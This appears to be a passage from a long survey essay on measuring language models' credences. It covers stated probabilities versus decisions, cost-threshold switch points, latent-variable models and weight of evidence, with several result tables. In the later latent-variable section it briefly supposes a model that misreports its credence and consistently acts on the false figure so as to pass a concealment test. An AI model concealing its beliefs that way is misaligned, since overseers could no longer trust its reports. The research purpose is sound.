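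Systematically wrong reports can also meet both conditions. Suppose a model has credences of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for three groups of patients and reports 0.1, 0.25 and 0.4. Each report is half the credence, but the reports still distinguish the same patients and put them in the same order. If the model diagnoses the disease when it reports 0.4, we can always explain the diagnosis by supposing that the model especially dislikes missing a case. The conditions therefore test whether the reports contain the right information and put the patients in the right order, but can't show that the numbers are right.

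### Four diagnosis tasks

Yamin and colleagues applied the conditions to four diagnostic tasks, covering structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. The first two tasks use real patient data, and the other two use probability models built by a paediatrics expert. For each task they sampled 200 cases and repeated every question five times. In one conversation a language model gave the probability that the patient had the condition. In another it said whether it could decide, and what it would decide if it had to. The researchers treated "can't decide" as a third action.

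The table shows how much the error in predicting who had the condition fell when the predictions used a model's choice as well as its reported probability. If the reported probabilities reflected all the information behind the choices, every figure would be about zero.

| Model | Heart disease | Colic | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.9% | 6.9% | 1.9% | 0.9% | 4.9% |
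| DeepSeek R1 | 22.4% | −3.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.4% | 6.3% | −0.1% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6% | 11.1% | 5.0% | 30.1% | 15.2% |

A separate statistical test found that the models' choices contained some information missing from their percentages in all 16 combinations of model and task, but the amount was often small for the stronger models. The exception was heart disease, where DeepSeek R1's choices contained a good deal of information, absent from its percentages, about which patients had the disease.

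The models did better on monotonicity. Choices reliably moved in one direction with the reports in nine of the 16 combinations. In six they may have stayed flat at some point, and only Llama on the fever task showed a clear but tiny reversal. The conditions need to be considered together, as the diabetes results for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning show. Its choices added nothing to its reports, but they also didn't reliably change as the reports rose, so the zero in the table is weak evidence that it acted on its reported probability.

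The leftover information may come from noise in the model's reports rather than from a concealed credence. When the researchers asked for the same probability again, the replies had a standard deviation of about 0.10 on average. If a report is a noisy reading of a stable credence, a choice based on that credence is a second reading, and two noisy readings predict better than one. We could estimate how much of the effect is due to noise by checking how much a second report improves the predictions.

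Poor calibration doesn't explain the violations. When Yamin and colleagues recalibrated the reports, the estimated amount of leftover information rose in 15 of the 16 combinations. Recalibration can't restore information that a report never contained, and the method they used can lose some by giving different reports the same value.

The researchers also told the models that a proper scoring rule would determine their score. A credence shouldn't depend on the stakes, and for three of the four models the reports changed about as much as when the researchers simply repeated the question. Llama's reports changed by about 0.22 on average, more than twice their usual variation. Wilder, a co-author, concludes that strong models come close enough to meeting these conditions that it is useful to describe them as having beliefs, at least on simple tasks of this kind.

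### Penalties that models ignore

If the prompt says what the model should want, each choice can put a limit on its credence. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, let models answer a question or abstain. A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer cost $\lambda$ points, and abstaining scored zero. A model with credence *c* in its answer expects $c - (1-c)\lambda$ points from giving it, so it should answer only if

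$$c \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

This threshold is 0.5 for a penalty of 1, about 0.91 for a penalty of 10 and about 0.99 for a penalty of 100.

The ten models, which are now old, almost never abstained. On a set of very hard academic questions with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence averaged 67%, and it made the decision its stated confidence implied only 26% of the time. No model did so more than 62% of the time. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

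If we take its choice at face value, a model that answers despite a penalty of 100 has a credence of at least 0.99. That is hard to accept for GPT-5-nano, which stated an average confidence of 51%. The models also behaved nearly the same whether the penalty was 0.1 or 100, which suggests that they had a strong habit of answering and gave the penalty little weight. If so, their choices are weak evidence of their credences. Wang and colleagues allow for the alternative that some internal probability fits the decisions better than the stated confidence does.

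### Bets against the model's own forecast

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, used bets on 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether one of three AI companies would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. They measured each model's confidence in "Yes" by asking for a probability and by using its output probabilities. In a separate prompt, they gave the model the crowd's probability as a market price and an imaginary $100 to bet. Under one of the two goals they set, the best fraction to stake on "Yes" at credence *p* and market price *m* is (*p* − *m*)/(1 − *m*). A model with a credence of 0.554 should therefore bet $18.30 when the price is 0.454.

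The direction of a bet is more informative than its size, because interpreting it requires fewer assumptions about preferences. Anyone who has to bet, and would rather have more money than less, should choose "Yes" if their credence is above the market price and "No" if it is below, however they feel about risk. The models' bets went in the direction their measured confidence implied at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet against their measured confidence more often than not. Most models could bet correctly on a fair coin, so arithmetic wasn't the main problem.

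The models received the market price only when they bet, and this may have changed their credences. A model that moved part of the way towards the price would have reason to bet less, but not to switch sides. If its first forecast was 30% and it moved to 40% after receiving a price of 45%, it should still bet on "No". But an example in the prompt could have caused reversals. The sample prompt that Pal and colleagues print explains the calculation with a single example, a bet on "Yes", which a model might copy. Where a forecast was already close to the price, a small random change would also be enough to reverse the bet.

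In another experiment, they told a model that its answer was incorrect and recorded whether it changed its answer. Whatever a model gains by keeping its answer, it should do so more often when it is more confident. They scored this from −1 to 1, where 1 means that models always kept their answers more often at higher levels of confidence. GPT-4o scored 0.84 on average across four sets of questions. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.59 when they measured confidence by repeated sampling but only 0.04 when they used output probabilities. Choices can help us compare ways of measuring confidence, because the method that better predicts what a model does is more likely to be tracking the credence it acts on.

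Pal and colleagues offer two explanations for the mismatches. The measurements may miss the confidence that a model acts on, or the model may have no fixed confidence to measure. They suspect both explanations are partly true.

### The point where decisions switch

A series of decisions with different stakes can give an estimate of the credence itself. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, showed models a table of past cases, each with up to five yes-or-no features and an outcome, and asked about a new case. In separate conversations, a model reported the probability of a positive outcome and made nine decisions about whether to label the case positive. Only the costs of the two possible mistakes changed from one decision to the next. To keep the expected cost as low as possible, a model should label the case positive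 when its credence is above

$$\tau = \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP} + c_{FN}}$$

where $c_{FP}$ is the cost of a false positive and $c_{FN}$ the cost of a false negative. If false positives cost 7 and false negatives cost 3, the threshold is 0.7. A model that says yes at every threshold up to 0.6 and no from 0.7 upwards has revealed a credence between 0.6 and 0.7.

This works only if the decisions switch once. If a model answers yes at 0.3, no at 0.4 and yes at 0.5, its decisions don't reveal a single credence. The table shows how often the decisions were consistent with one switch point. Nine decisions made by coin toss would be consistent with one about 2% of the time.

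| Model | No features | Five features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high reasoning | 100% | 98.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning | 100% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 85.3% | 84.1% |
| Llama 4, with reasoning | 100% | 56.3% |
| Qwen 3.6, no reasoning | 71.4% | 44.5% |

When a set of decisions had a single switch point, Sun and colleagues compared the credence it implied with the probability the model reported. The two were close for the three models at the top of the table and further apart for Llama and Qwen. GPT-5.5's gap was larger without reasoning than with it. The comparison leaves out the most erratic sets of decisions, which makes the weaker models look better than they are.

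A switch point reveals a credence only if the model adopts the error penalties in the prompt. Suppose its credence is 0.5 but it regards false negatives as twice as bad as the prompt's penalties imply. It will then switch at 2/3, exactly as if it had a credence of 2/3 and accepted the penalties. The worry is realistic, since Sun and colleagues cite a later study by Yamin and others in which models tended to revert to their own preferences instead of the user's. But if a model used different penalties, its switch points would normally disagree with the probabilities it reported. Close agreement across many probabilities is therefore evidence that the model accepted the penalties and acted on roughly the probability it reported.

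Sun and colleagues also gave GPT-5.5 its own reported probability, without the table of cases, and asked it only to choose. Much like Ramsey's coin, this test shows how the model chooses when we know which probability it is supposed to use. With medium reasoning, its choices fitted the probability every time, compared with 98.4% when it reported and chose in separate conversations. The few mismatches in separate conversations therefore probably came from using a different probability for the decision than for the report. Without reasoning, its choices fitted only 87.7% of the time, even when it was given the probability. It may have handled the costs badly or not fully accepted the probability, and either would make its choices a poor guide to its credence.

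### Are these choices only more text?

A sceptic can object that the models in these experiments only produced text and never acted. "Decision: 1" is a string of tokens from the same network that produces "Probability: 0.37". No patient received treatment, and according to the betting prompt, no real money would change hands. Agreement between reports and choices may therefore show only that a model writes consistent text.

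Writing text can be an action. A model connected to a search engine searches by writing a query, and one connected to a stockbroker's system trades by writing an order. Whether text counts as an action depends on its effects and on whether the model's other behaviour takes account of them.

The objection is stronger for the diagnosis tasks. The prompt defined "Yes" as meaning that the patient was likely to have the condition, so the "decision" is very close to a second, cruder report of the probability. A model that says 80% and then "Yes" has been consistent about what is likely, but it hasn't chosen whether to treat the patient. The decisions in the experiment by Sun and colleagues are further from the reports, because the right choice depends on the costs as well as the probability. A habit of writing "95%" wouldn't by itself produce nine decisions that switch at 0.95 or any other point.

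Even there, the model may not have had the probability before it was asked. The prompt contained all the data, so a model could calculate a probability from the table in each conversation and compare it with the threshold. Agreement then shows that it calculated consistently. For the proposition that Fincher directed *Fight Club*, the prompt contains nothing to calculate from, so the same agreement would be better evidence of a credence the model already had. A model can also learn to choose well without using a probability that it can report. When Sun and colleagues trained a model only on its decisions, its decisions improved much more than its reported probabilities.

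Bets with imaginary money are also weak evidence, because a model loses nothing by betting on a claim it doesn't believe. Choices are better evidence when a mistake would spoil a task the model is trying to complete. If a model says that a software library contains a certain function, and then writes a long program that depends on the function without checking, it is acting as if the claim were true. To conclude this, we have to assume that the model is trying to write a working program, which is easier to defend than assuming that it wants an imaginary $2.

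## Does one hidden number explain many different answers?

A model's stated confidence and its choices could both be imperfect measurements of the same credence, even when they conflict. A model that gave 60% might have given 50% with slightly different reasoning, and it may bet less readily than it acts in other ways. Similarly, psychologists treat intelligence as a latent variable because one wrong answer on a test doesn't show how intelligent someone is.

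In a September 2026 study, Smolin and Wilder apply this idea to language models by inferring a single number from some of a model's answers and using it to predict the rest.

### From a hidden number to an answer

Let *z*, a number between 0 and 1, be a model's degree of belief that a certain patient has chronic kidney disease. Smolin and Wilder assume that *z* affects the model's answers as follows:

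1. Each patient has their own *z*. The researchers estimate from the data how common different values are.
2. If the prompt asks for a probability, the reply *r* is scattered around *z*:

$$r \mid z \sim \mathrm{Beta}\bigl(z\phi,\ (1-z)\phi\bigr)$$

3. If the prompt asks for a yes-or-no decision, the log-odds of "yes" rise in a straight line with the log-odds of *z*:

$$\log\frac{\Pr(a_j=1\mid z)}{\Pr(a_j=0\mid z)} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

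4. Once *z* is given, the answers are independent of one another.

The Beta distribution in step 2 describes quantities between 0 and 1. Here its average is *z*, and a larger $\phi$ means less scatter. In step 3, $a_j$ is 1 if the model answers "yes" to question *j*. The slope $\beta_j$ is how strongly that decision depends on *z*. It must be positive, in line with the theory that choices should move in one direction as a credence rises. The values of $\alpha_j$, $\beta_j$ and $\phi$ are the same for every patient, so the researchers can't improve a bad fit by changing the rule from one patient to the next.

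Step 4 makes the idea testable. If a model tends to screen the patients it assigns high probabilities to, *z* has to account for all of that connection.

### One patient by hand

Suppose a model reports a 30% chance that a patient has kidney disease. In a second conversation, the prompt says to screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 10%, and the model screens. In a third, the threshold is 20%, and the model declines.

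To keep the arithmetic short, we consider five values of *z*, all equally likely at the start. We set $\phi$ to 10 and assume that the odds that the model screens are the fourth power of the ratio of the odds of *z* to the odds of the threshold. If *z* is 0.3, its odds are 3/7. A threshold of 20% has odds of 1/4. The ratio is 1.71 and its fourth power is 8.6, so the model would decline about 10% of the time. If *z* is 0.2, it would decline half the time. A refusal is therefore evidence for 0.2 over 0.3, by almost five to one.

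The table shows the probability of each value of *z* after each answer.

| *z* | After it reports 30% | After it screens at 10% | After it declines at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6% | 3% | 17% |
| 0.2 | 21% | 21% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 31% | 33% | 19% |
| 0.4 | 27% | 28% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 15% | 0.3% |

The first decision changes little, because a model with almost any of these values would have screened at 10%. The second decision lowers the average estimate of *z* to 0.21, well below the reported 30%.

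We can now predict whether the model will screen the patient at a threshold of 33.3%, an answer we haven't used. The report alone gives a 46% chance that it will, and the report and the two decisions together give 13%. If predictions like this one keep failing across hundreds of patients, no single number explains the answers.

### Predicting the answers held back

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model read a real patient's profile from an American health survey and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. The second used transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf. The model saw what one innocent player could see and judged whether another player was a werewolf. In the third, the model read the materials of a social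 science experiment and judged which of two conditions would produce the higher average response.

For each case, the researchers asked 16 questions in separate conversations, and the model reasoned before every answer. One question asked for a probability, one for a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one for a choice among five ranges of probability. The other 13 asked for decisions, such as whether to screen the patient or vote the player out.

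They learned the rules that connect *z* to each answer from one set of cases and tested those rules on another. In one test they inferred *z* from the three probability questions and predicted the 13 decisions, and in another they did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, which is how often a prediction correctly orders two cases that the model answered differently. Guessing would score 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. Less capable models scored much lower.

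They also checked whether a second hidden number would improve the predictions, as it should if, for instance, reports came from one source and decisions from another. Adding a second number and allowing more flexible curves instead of a straight line each made almost no difference.

These results are good evidence that a strong model's answers have a common source. But the prompts contained the evidence, as in the experiment by Sun and colleagues, so that source may be a judgement the model works out afresh each time. To test remembered facts, such as who directed *Fight Club*, researchers would need hundreds of questions about films, because one proposition isn't enough to show how a model's answers depend on *z*.

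### The same stakes in three forms

Twelve of the 13 decisions come with explicit stakes, in three forms that should lead to the same choice. One form is a rule to screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%. Another is a statement that missing a case is four times as bad as screening a healthy patient. The third is a bet that wins four points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise. Anyone who wants the best average result should screen the patient or take the bet when their credence that the patient has the disease is above 0.2. The researchers also used thresholds of 5%, 10% and 33.3%.

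The fitted formula gives the value of *z* at which a model is equally likely to say yes or no:

$$z^*_j = \frac{1}{1+e^{\alpha_j/\beta_j}}$$

For example, if $\alpha_j$ is 2.2 and $\beta_j$ is 2, the model switches at about 0.25. GPT-5.6 Terra's switch points were close to the thresholds in the prompts. Qwen3 32B's were further away and Gemma 3 4B's further still, and in these weaker models the switch points also depended on the form of the question. Models often needed a higher *z* to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form.

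Smolin and Wilder don't call this irrational, since a dislike of risk could explain it. They suggest that weaker models also have degrees of belief, but don't necessarily hold them as probabilities. A model that puts the risk at 25% and refuses a bet worth taking above 20% may be taking all such bets only above 30%. This would show in the pattern over hundreds of cases, but not in a single refusal.

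The framing effects also bear on a harder test, in which the researchers predicted decisions in a form they had not used to learn the rules. They replaced the separate rules with a shared one:

$$\log\frac{\Pr(a_j=1\mid z)}{\Pr(a_j=0\mid z)} = \alpha + \beta\left[\log\frac{z}{1-z} - \log\frac{\tau_j}{1-\tau_j}\right]$$

Here $\tau_j$ is the threshold that the prompt implies. They learned $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from two forms and predicted the third, then did the same with the three domains. They also combined the two tests. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked decisions almost perfectly and accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. For weaker models, the predictions were much less accurate than before. We would expect this if each form had its own switch point, because a rule learned from the other two forms would put it in the wrong place.

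### How much one stated probability retains

Asking 16 questions about every claim would take a lot of compute, so Smolin and Wilder measured how much predictive accuracy they would lose by asking only for a probability. They predicted each of the other answers twice, once from the reported probability alone and once from all the remaining answers, and compared how far each prediction beat chance. For the best models, the reported probability alone kept more than 90% of the improvement over chance. For example, if predictions from all the remaining answers ranked 90% of pairs correctly, predictions from the probability alone would rank at least 86% correctly. For weaker models, the probability alone kept much less of the improvement.

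This helps interpret the finding in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that models' decisions contain information missing from their reports. One explanation was that each report is a noisy reading of a stable credence. Smolin and Wilder checked whether decisions added any information about the true outcome beyond what *z* provided. For highly capable models, the average addition was below 5% on their scale. However, the domains differ from those in the earlier study, and the test is lenient because they inferred *z* partly from the same decisions.

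For a strong model, then, asking once may be almost as informative as asking 16 times. But the comparison measures only how well a report predicts the model's other answers, not whether the reported number is right.

### What sets the scale of *z*

The method assumes that a model's reports are right on average, since step 2 scatters them around *z*. If the odds of a model's credence were always twice the odds it reports, its credence would be one third when it reports 20%. Smolin and Wilder's method would still put *z* at about 0.2, because only the value of $\alpha_j$ in the formula for decisions would change. The predictions would be as good as before, so the prediction scores would not reveal the error.

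The switch points might reveal this distortion. If this model follows an instruction to screen at a probability of one third, it will begin screening when *z* is only 0.2. GPT-5.6 Terra's switch points were close to the instructed thresholds, which is evidence against a distortion of this size. Like any use of switch points, this assumes that the model accepts the stakes in the prompt.

Even a perfect match between the model's reports and its decisions would not rule out a different credence elsewhere in the network. The model may write "about 20%" in its reasoning every time and compare that figure with the threshold, even if some other state of the network corresponds to a credence of one third. If credence is defined as whatever number guides the model's choices, then its credence is 0.2. A test for concealment would still have a serious gap, because a model that misreported its credence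 and acted on the false figure throughout would pass.

### A regression formula would pass too

Health researchers could use patient records to fit a formula that calculates the risk of kidney disease from age, blood pressure and a few other facts. A short program could then report this risk when asked and recommend screening whenever the risk exceeds a threshold. That one number would explain all the program's answers, more exactly than *z* explains those of any language model, yet few people would say that the program believes anything.

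Wilder agrees that a system doesn't have beliefs just because its behavior is predictable. The prediction has to work by treating the system as a roughly rational agent, one that believes what it ought to, given its purposes and information. The formula nearly meets this condition within its narrow domain. It fails when it has no input for a relevant piece of information, such as a note that the blood pressure readings belong to another patient, which a language model can take into account. The transfer between domains also shows that the rule connecting *z* to decisions isn't specific to kidney disease.

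Researchers who set aside what belief really is can accept that the formula passes. If a vacuum cleaner can have a quasi-belief about the shape of a flat, the formula can have a quasi-credence about a patient. Their concern should be whether *z* is about the wrong thing. A model might score patients by how worrying they seem, and that score might influence both its probabilities and its decisions. Because worrying patients are more often ill, the score would behave much like a credence. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* acknowledges the general difficulty that behaviour can't distinguish an agent with beliefs about an outcome from one whose preferences happen to track it, and chooses to count whatever carries information about the outcome as belief. Researchers could separate worry from credence by describing two groups of patients with the same risk of illness, where a missed diagnosis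 would harm only one group. A credence should be the same for both groups.

Researchers also disagree about whether one can use a latent variable without taking a position on whether it is real. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that a consistent interpretation of such models in psychology has to treat the hidden variable as real. In *Methodological empiricism*, Peterson describes the opposing operationalist view that latent traits exist only through the equations that define them.

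Step 4 favours the realist reading, because a real common cause would explain why the answers are independent given *z*, while there is no obvious reason to expect this if *z* is only a summary. This still leaves open whether *z* is a belief, since a vacuum cleaner's map is also real and also explains its movements. The operationalist view has the same drawback as the definition of belief in *BASIL*, which is that it doesn't allow *z* to be a wrong measurement.

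Borsboom and his co-authors also warn that models of differences between people don't by themselves describe a process inside any one person. Similarly, *z* explains why a language model screens one patient and not another, but it doesn't follow that in any one conversation the network first arrived at 0.21 and then used it to decide.

### Equal credences that respond differently

A single number may predict a model's answers now without predicting how they will change. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, and every bias is equally likely at first. After *k* heads in *n* tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss should be

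$$p = \frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

Someone who has seen one head in two tosses of a coin and someone who has seen twenty heads in forty both have a credence of 0.5 that the next toss will land heads. If it does, the first person's credence rises to 3/5, or 0.60, and the second's only to 22/43, or about 0.51. The new toss changes the first person's view of the coin much more because two tosses leave almost any bias possible, whereas forty make a large bias unlikely.

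*Ambiguity coherence and performance* traces the distinction to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who in 1921 separated the balance of evidence (which way it points) from its weight (how much relevant evidence there is).

Some researchers instead use "weight of evidence" to mean how much evidence shifts the odds. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) adds up these shifts on a logarithmic scale as a model receives up to 16 pieces of evidence. In this sense, twenty heads in forty tosses have no weight for deciding whether a coin lands heads 75% or 25% of the time, because that result is equally likely either way. In Keynes's sense, the forty tosses have twenty times the weight of two tosses.

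Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured weight in Keynes's sense in nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. They gave a model evidence about a coin, added *m* new tosses, and recorded its new estimate of the chance of heads. By varying the share of heads in the old evidence ($\pi$) and in the new tosses ($\kappa$), they could fit the equation

$$p_{\text{new}} = c + a\pi + S\kappa$$

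where *a* is the influence of the old evidence and *S* that of the new. The weight of the model's earlier belief, measured in tosses, is then

$$w = m\,\frac{a}{S}$$

For an ideal reasoner with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, *a* is 64/82 and *S* is 16/82, so *w* is 64, which correctly matches the number of old tosses.

The researchers presented the same 64 tosses either as a full record or as a summary of the number of heads and tails. An ideal reasoner would treat the two alike. Across the nine models, the record had the effect of 20 to 53 tosses and the summary had the effect of 9 to 151, and the largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. For six of the models, the researchers also took records and summaries that had led to almost the same estimate and added the same 16 tosses to each. In five of the six, the estimates then moved by different amounts. In four of those five,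 the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far with the summary as with the record. In the fifth, Qwen3.8-27B, it moved further with the record.

Two equal credences can differ in how much they resist new evidence, either because of the evidence behind them or, in these models, merely because of how the prompt presents that evidence. So resistance isn't a simple test of how high a credence is, though Hofweber and colleagues' proposal might suggest it is.

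Li and colleagues propose that models carry forward an answer without the evidence behind it, and recover the weight of that evidence by attending to the text again. In one test, they prevented Llama 3.1 8B from attending to the first 48 of 64 tosses when it predicted the next one. Although the network had already processed those tosses, the record's influence on the prediction fell to 34% of its earlier value, and the weight fell to 29%.

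When three of the models reasoned before answering, they gave the record and the summary each a weight of 58 to 67 tosses. They wrote down the counts, added the new tosses and calculated the answer from the total. When they miscounted, the answer usually followed the wrong count. Claude Opus 5.5, whose reasoning can't be turned off, and Gemini 4 Argon, which rarely reasoned in this test, also gave each a weight near 64. Without reasoning, GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the record.

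This study also limits the claim that a single number explains a model's answers. Llama 3.1 8B's output probability for heads as the next outcome depended strongly on a record of 64 tosses and hardly at all on a statement of the coin's bias. When the model instead estimated the number of heads in the next hundred tosses, its answer depended on the statement and hardly at all on the record. Describing what this model expects of the coin therefore takes at least two numbers. The difference between the two kinds of answer was smaller in larger models. Smolin and Wilder would not have detected it, because all 16 of their questions ask for an explicit answer after reasoning.

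Their questions couldn't reveal differences in weight either, because each one can be answered from the current probability alone. A second hidden number for weight therefore wouldn't have helped predict the answers. Researchers could look for such a number by adding the same new evidence to every case, such as another test result for each patient, and repeating the 16 questions. If two patients had the same *z* before the result but different values afterwards, and the result was equally strong evidence in both cases, the original *z* would have left out part of what the model believed.

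## Does the credence belong to the model, the conversation or the character?

Smolin and Wilder asked their 16 questions in separate conversations and treated the answers as measurements of a single credence. This assumes that the conversations share a credence, which isn't always true. Suppose two users talk to the same model in separate conversations, and one says that a negotiation has ended in a deal while the other says that the talks have collapsed. The model might put the chance of a deal at 0.95 in the first conversation and 0.05 in the second. A single believer who held both credences would be badly incoherent, but both may be reasonable if each conversation has its own credence. In that case, the average of 0.5 isn't the credence in either conversation.

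Researchers therefore have to decide whose credence they want to measure before they can decide which answers to combine.

### Weights, conversations and characters

The simplest candidate is the model itself, the network with its fixed parameters, or weights. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, summarise three reasons why Chalmers rejects it. A model is an abstract function that could exist without any computer running it, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single set of beliefs fits it. The last reason matters most for measurement, and Goldstein and Lederman accept it too.

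The hardware isn't a good candidate either. A computer in New York may produce one reply and a computer in Texas the next, and a single chip can process many conversations at once. Chalmers instead attributes quasi-beliefs to a "thread", a series of processing steps, each of which passes the conversation so far to the next. A thread continues even if the company running the chatbot switches to another model partway through.

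Beckmann and Butlin think such a switch brings in a new mind. As a model processes a conversation, it stores numbers for each token and uses them to predict later ones. Another model can't use these numbers, so it has to compute its own from the text. In one experiment they cite, Claude had to write a line that rhymed with "grab it", and the network's activity represented "rabbit" before the line began. If another model took over after the words "His hunger", it might aim for "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin therefore prefer the "virtual instance" among the candidates that earlier philosophers proposed. A virtual instance is one model running one conversation, on any hardware. If a service switches models just before a user asks "How sure are you?", the reply comes from the same thread but from a different virtual instance.

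We might not be able to tell from the text that the model had been switched. Congdon expects a program could alternate between two models at every token and still produce coherent replies, and concludes that threads exist, at most, on the scale of single tokens.

Jonathan Birch denies that anything with a mind persists through a conversation. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* quotes his comparison with a patient who sees a different doctor at every appointment, where passing on a full transcript doesn't turn the doctors into one person. The essay replies that two copies of a model with the same weights and the same text are more like doctors with identical brains and pasts. Beckmann and Butlin add that more than a transcript connects the steps of a conversation. They led the open-weight model Qwen 3 32B into claiming to be conscious, then altered the stored numbers for its earlier replies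 without changing the text. Asked ten times who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time with the original numbers and a language model every time with the altered ones.

Another possibility is that beliefs belong to the character a model plays, such as the helpful assistant. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, argue that it is at least plausible that characters have minds. In their view, a character exists in the exchange between user and model, not inside any one network, so it can survive a change of model. They contrast it with Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*. A character's replies can prove a prediction about it wrong. Wilson does nothing that could, so two people who predicted its behaviour from its supposed beliefs would have no reason to agree.

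Beckmann and Butlin propose two further candidates, both based on characters stable enough to recognise again. A mind might be one such character within one conversation, or the same character wherever a given model plays it. On the second proposal, one mind could believe both that the talks succeeded and that they failed, if two users had told it different things. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to a person who believes different things at different times. They don't choose between these proposals and the virtual instance.

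The candidates differ on which answers measure the same credence:

| Holder of the credence | Answers that belong together |
|---|---|
| The weights | All answers from the same model |
| A virtual instance | Answers in one conversation, until another model takes over |
| A thread | All answers in one conversation, whichever model gives them |
| A character in one conversation | Answers in one conversation, until the character changes |
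| A character across conversations | Answers from the same character and model, but only where it has received the same evidence |

### What changes when a model plays a part

We need to attribute separate credences to characters only if playing a character changes more than a model's words. Sturgeon, Africa and Black tested this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), using 15 historical characters. One was Charles Darwin, who would have believed that an invisible aether transmits light. They used probes to score statements by the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Training the model on 300 answers in a character's voice raised the scores of that character's false beliefs by only 0.05, and the model defended these beliefs 14% of the time when challenged. A more thorough method, which also trained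 the model on the character's descriptions of itself, raised the scores by 0.12, and the model defended the beliefs 62% of the time. Ordinary role-play therefore seems to leave most of the model's own view in place, while more thorough training begins to change it.

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found much larger changes in Gemma 3 27B. They gave it a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they are conscious. The internal signal for which answers were factual flipped back and forth as the script switched sides. In two other conversations, the signal reversed for questions about the conversation's topic but stayed roughly the same for general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. Science-fiction stories changed the signal much less.

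Lampinen and colleagues interpret the flips as role-play, not as changes in what the model knows or believes. Someone who attributes beliefs to characters could instead say that each side of the argument has its own beliefs. The results don't settle which interpretation is right, because the signal may track what the current role requires. But they suggest that whether the credence is assigned to the model, the conversation or the character matters more for some propositions than for others. Answers about who directed *Fight Club* may reflect much the same credence in most conversations, but the credence behind answers about a claim the model has just spent ten turns defending may vary from one conversation to the next.

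### Branching after the reasoning

Even without a character or new evidence, two conversations can diverge because the model reasons differently by chance. Smolin and Wilder measured how much this matters in Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. They took 30 cases from each of their three domains and had each model write five separate passages of reasoning about each case, such as how likely a patient was to have kidney disease, without asking for a number. They then continued each passage in five independent branches and asked for a probability in each, which gave 750 answers per model and domain.

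They summarised the results with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in answers about one case that comes from differences between the passages:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the average answers after different passages, and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance among answers that follow the same passage. Suppose half of the passages a model might write about a patient are reassuring, and after these it answers 15% or 25%, equally often. The other half are more worrying, and after these it answers 25% or 35%, equally often. The averages are 20% and 30%, each 5 points from the overall average of 25%, so $\sigma_b^2$ is 25. Each answer is also 5 points from the average for its passage, so $\sigma_w^2$ is 25, and the intraclass correlation is 25/50, or 0.5. The correlation would be 0 if the passages made no difference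 to the average, and 1 if every answer after the same passage were identical.

The actual values were typically around 0.5, so about half of the variation within a case came from which passage the model had written. These values don't measure the size of the variation, since answers that ranged only from 24% to 26% could give the same figure. The model might also have stated a probability in a passage without being asked, and its later answers could repeat it.

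A further experiment makes it less likely that copying is the full explanation. Smolin and Wilder sampled 20 passages of reasoning per case, asked all 16 questions after each, and again predicted decisions from reports and reports from decisions. Predictions were generally better when the report and the decision followed the same passage, sometimes by a wide margin. So the reasoning affected reports and decisions together, as we would expect if it had changed a credence. Predictions based on answers that followed a different passage were usually still better than chance, which suggests that instances of the same model start from similar views. Smolin and Wilder conclude that it is sometimes useful to distinguish an instance's beliefs from those of the model.

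### A secret that the model doesn't keep

If a conversation has beliefs of its own, they should last from one turn to the next unless something changes them. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a version of Twenty Questions. A model received a list of ten numbers or, in a second version, ten things such as animals. It had to choose one secretly and answer yes-or-no questions from another model trying to guess it. After every turn, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the copy which item the model had chosen. The main conversation continued without this question, so the reply couldn't influence later answers.

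The table shows how often four models, all now old, changed their reported choice from one turn to the next when they didn't reason before answering.

| Model | Numbers | Things |
|---|---|---|
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 38% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 43% | 23% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 12% |

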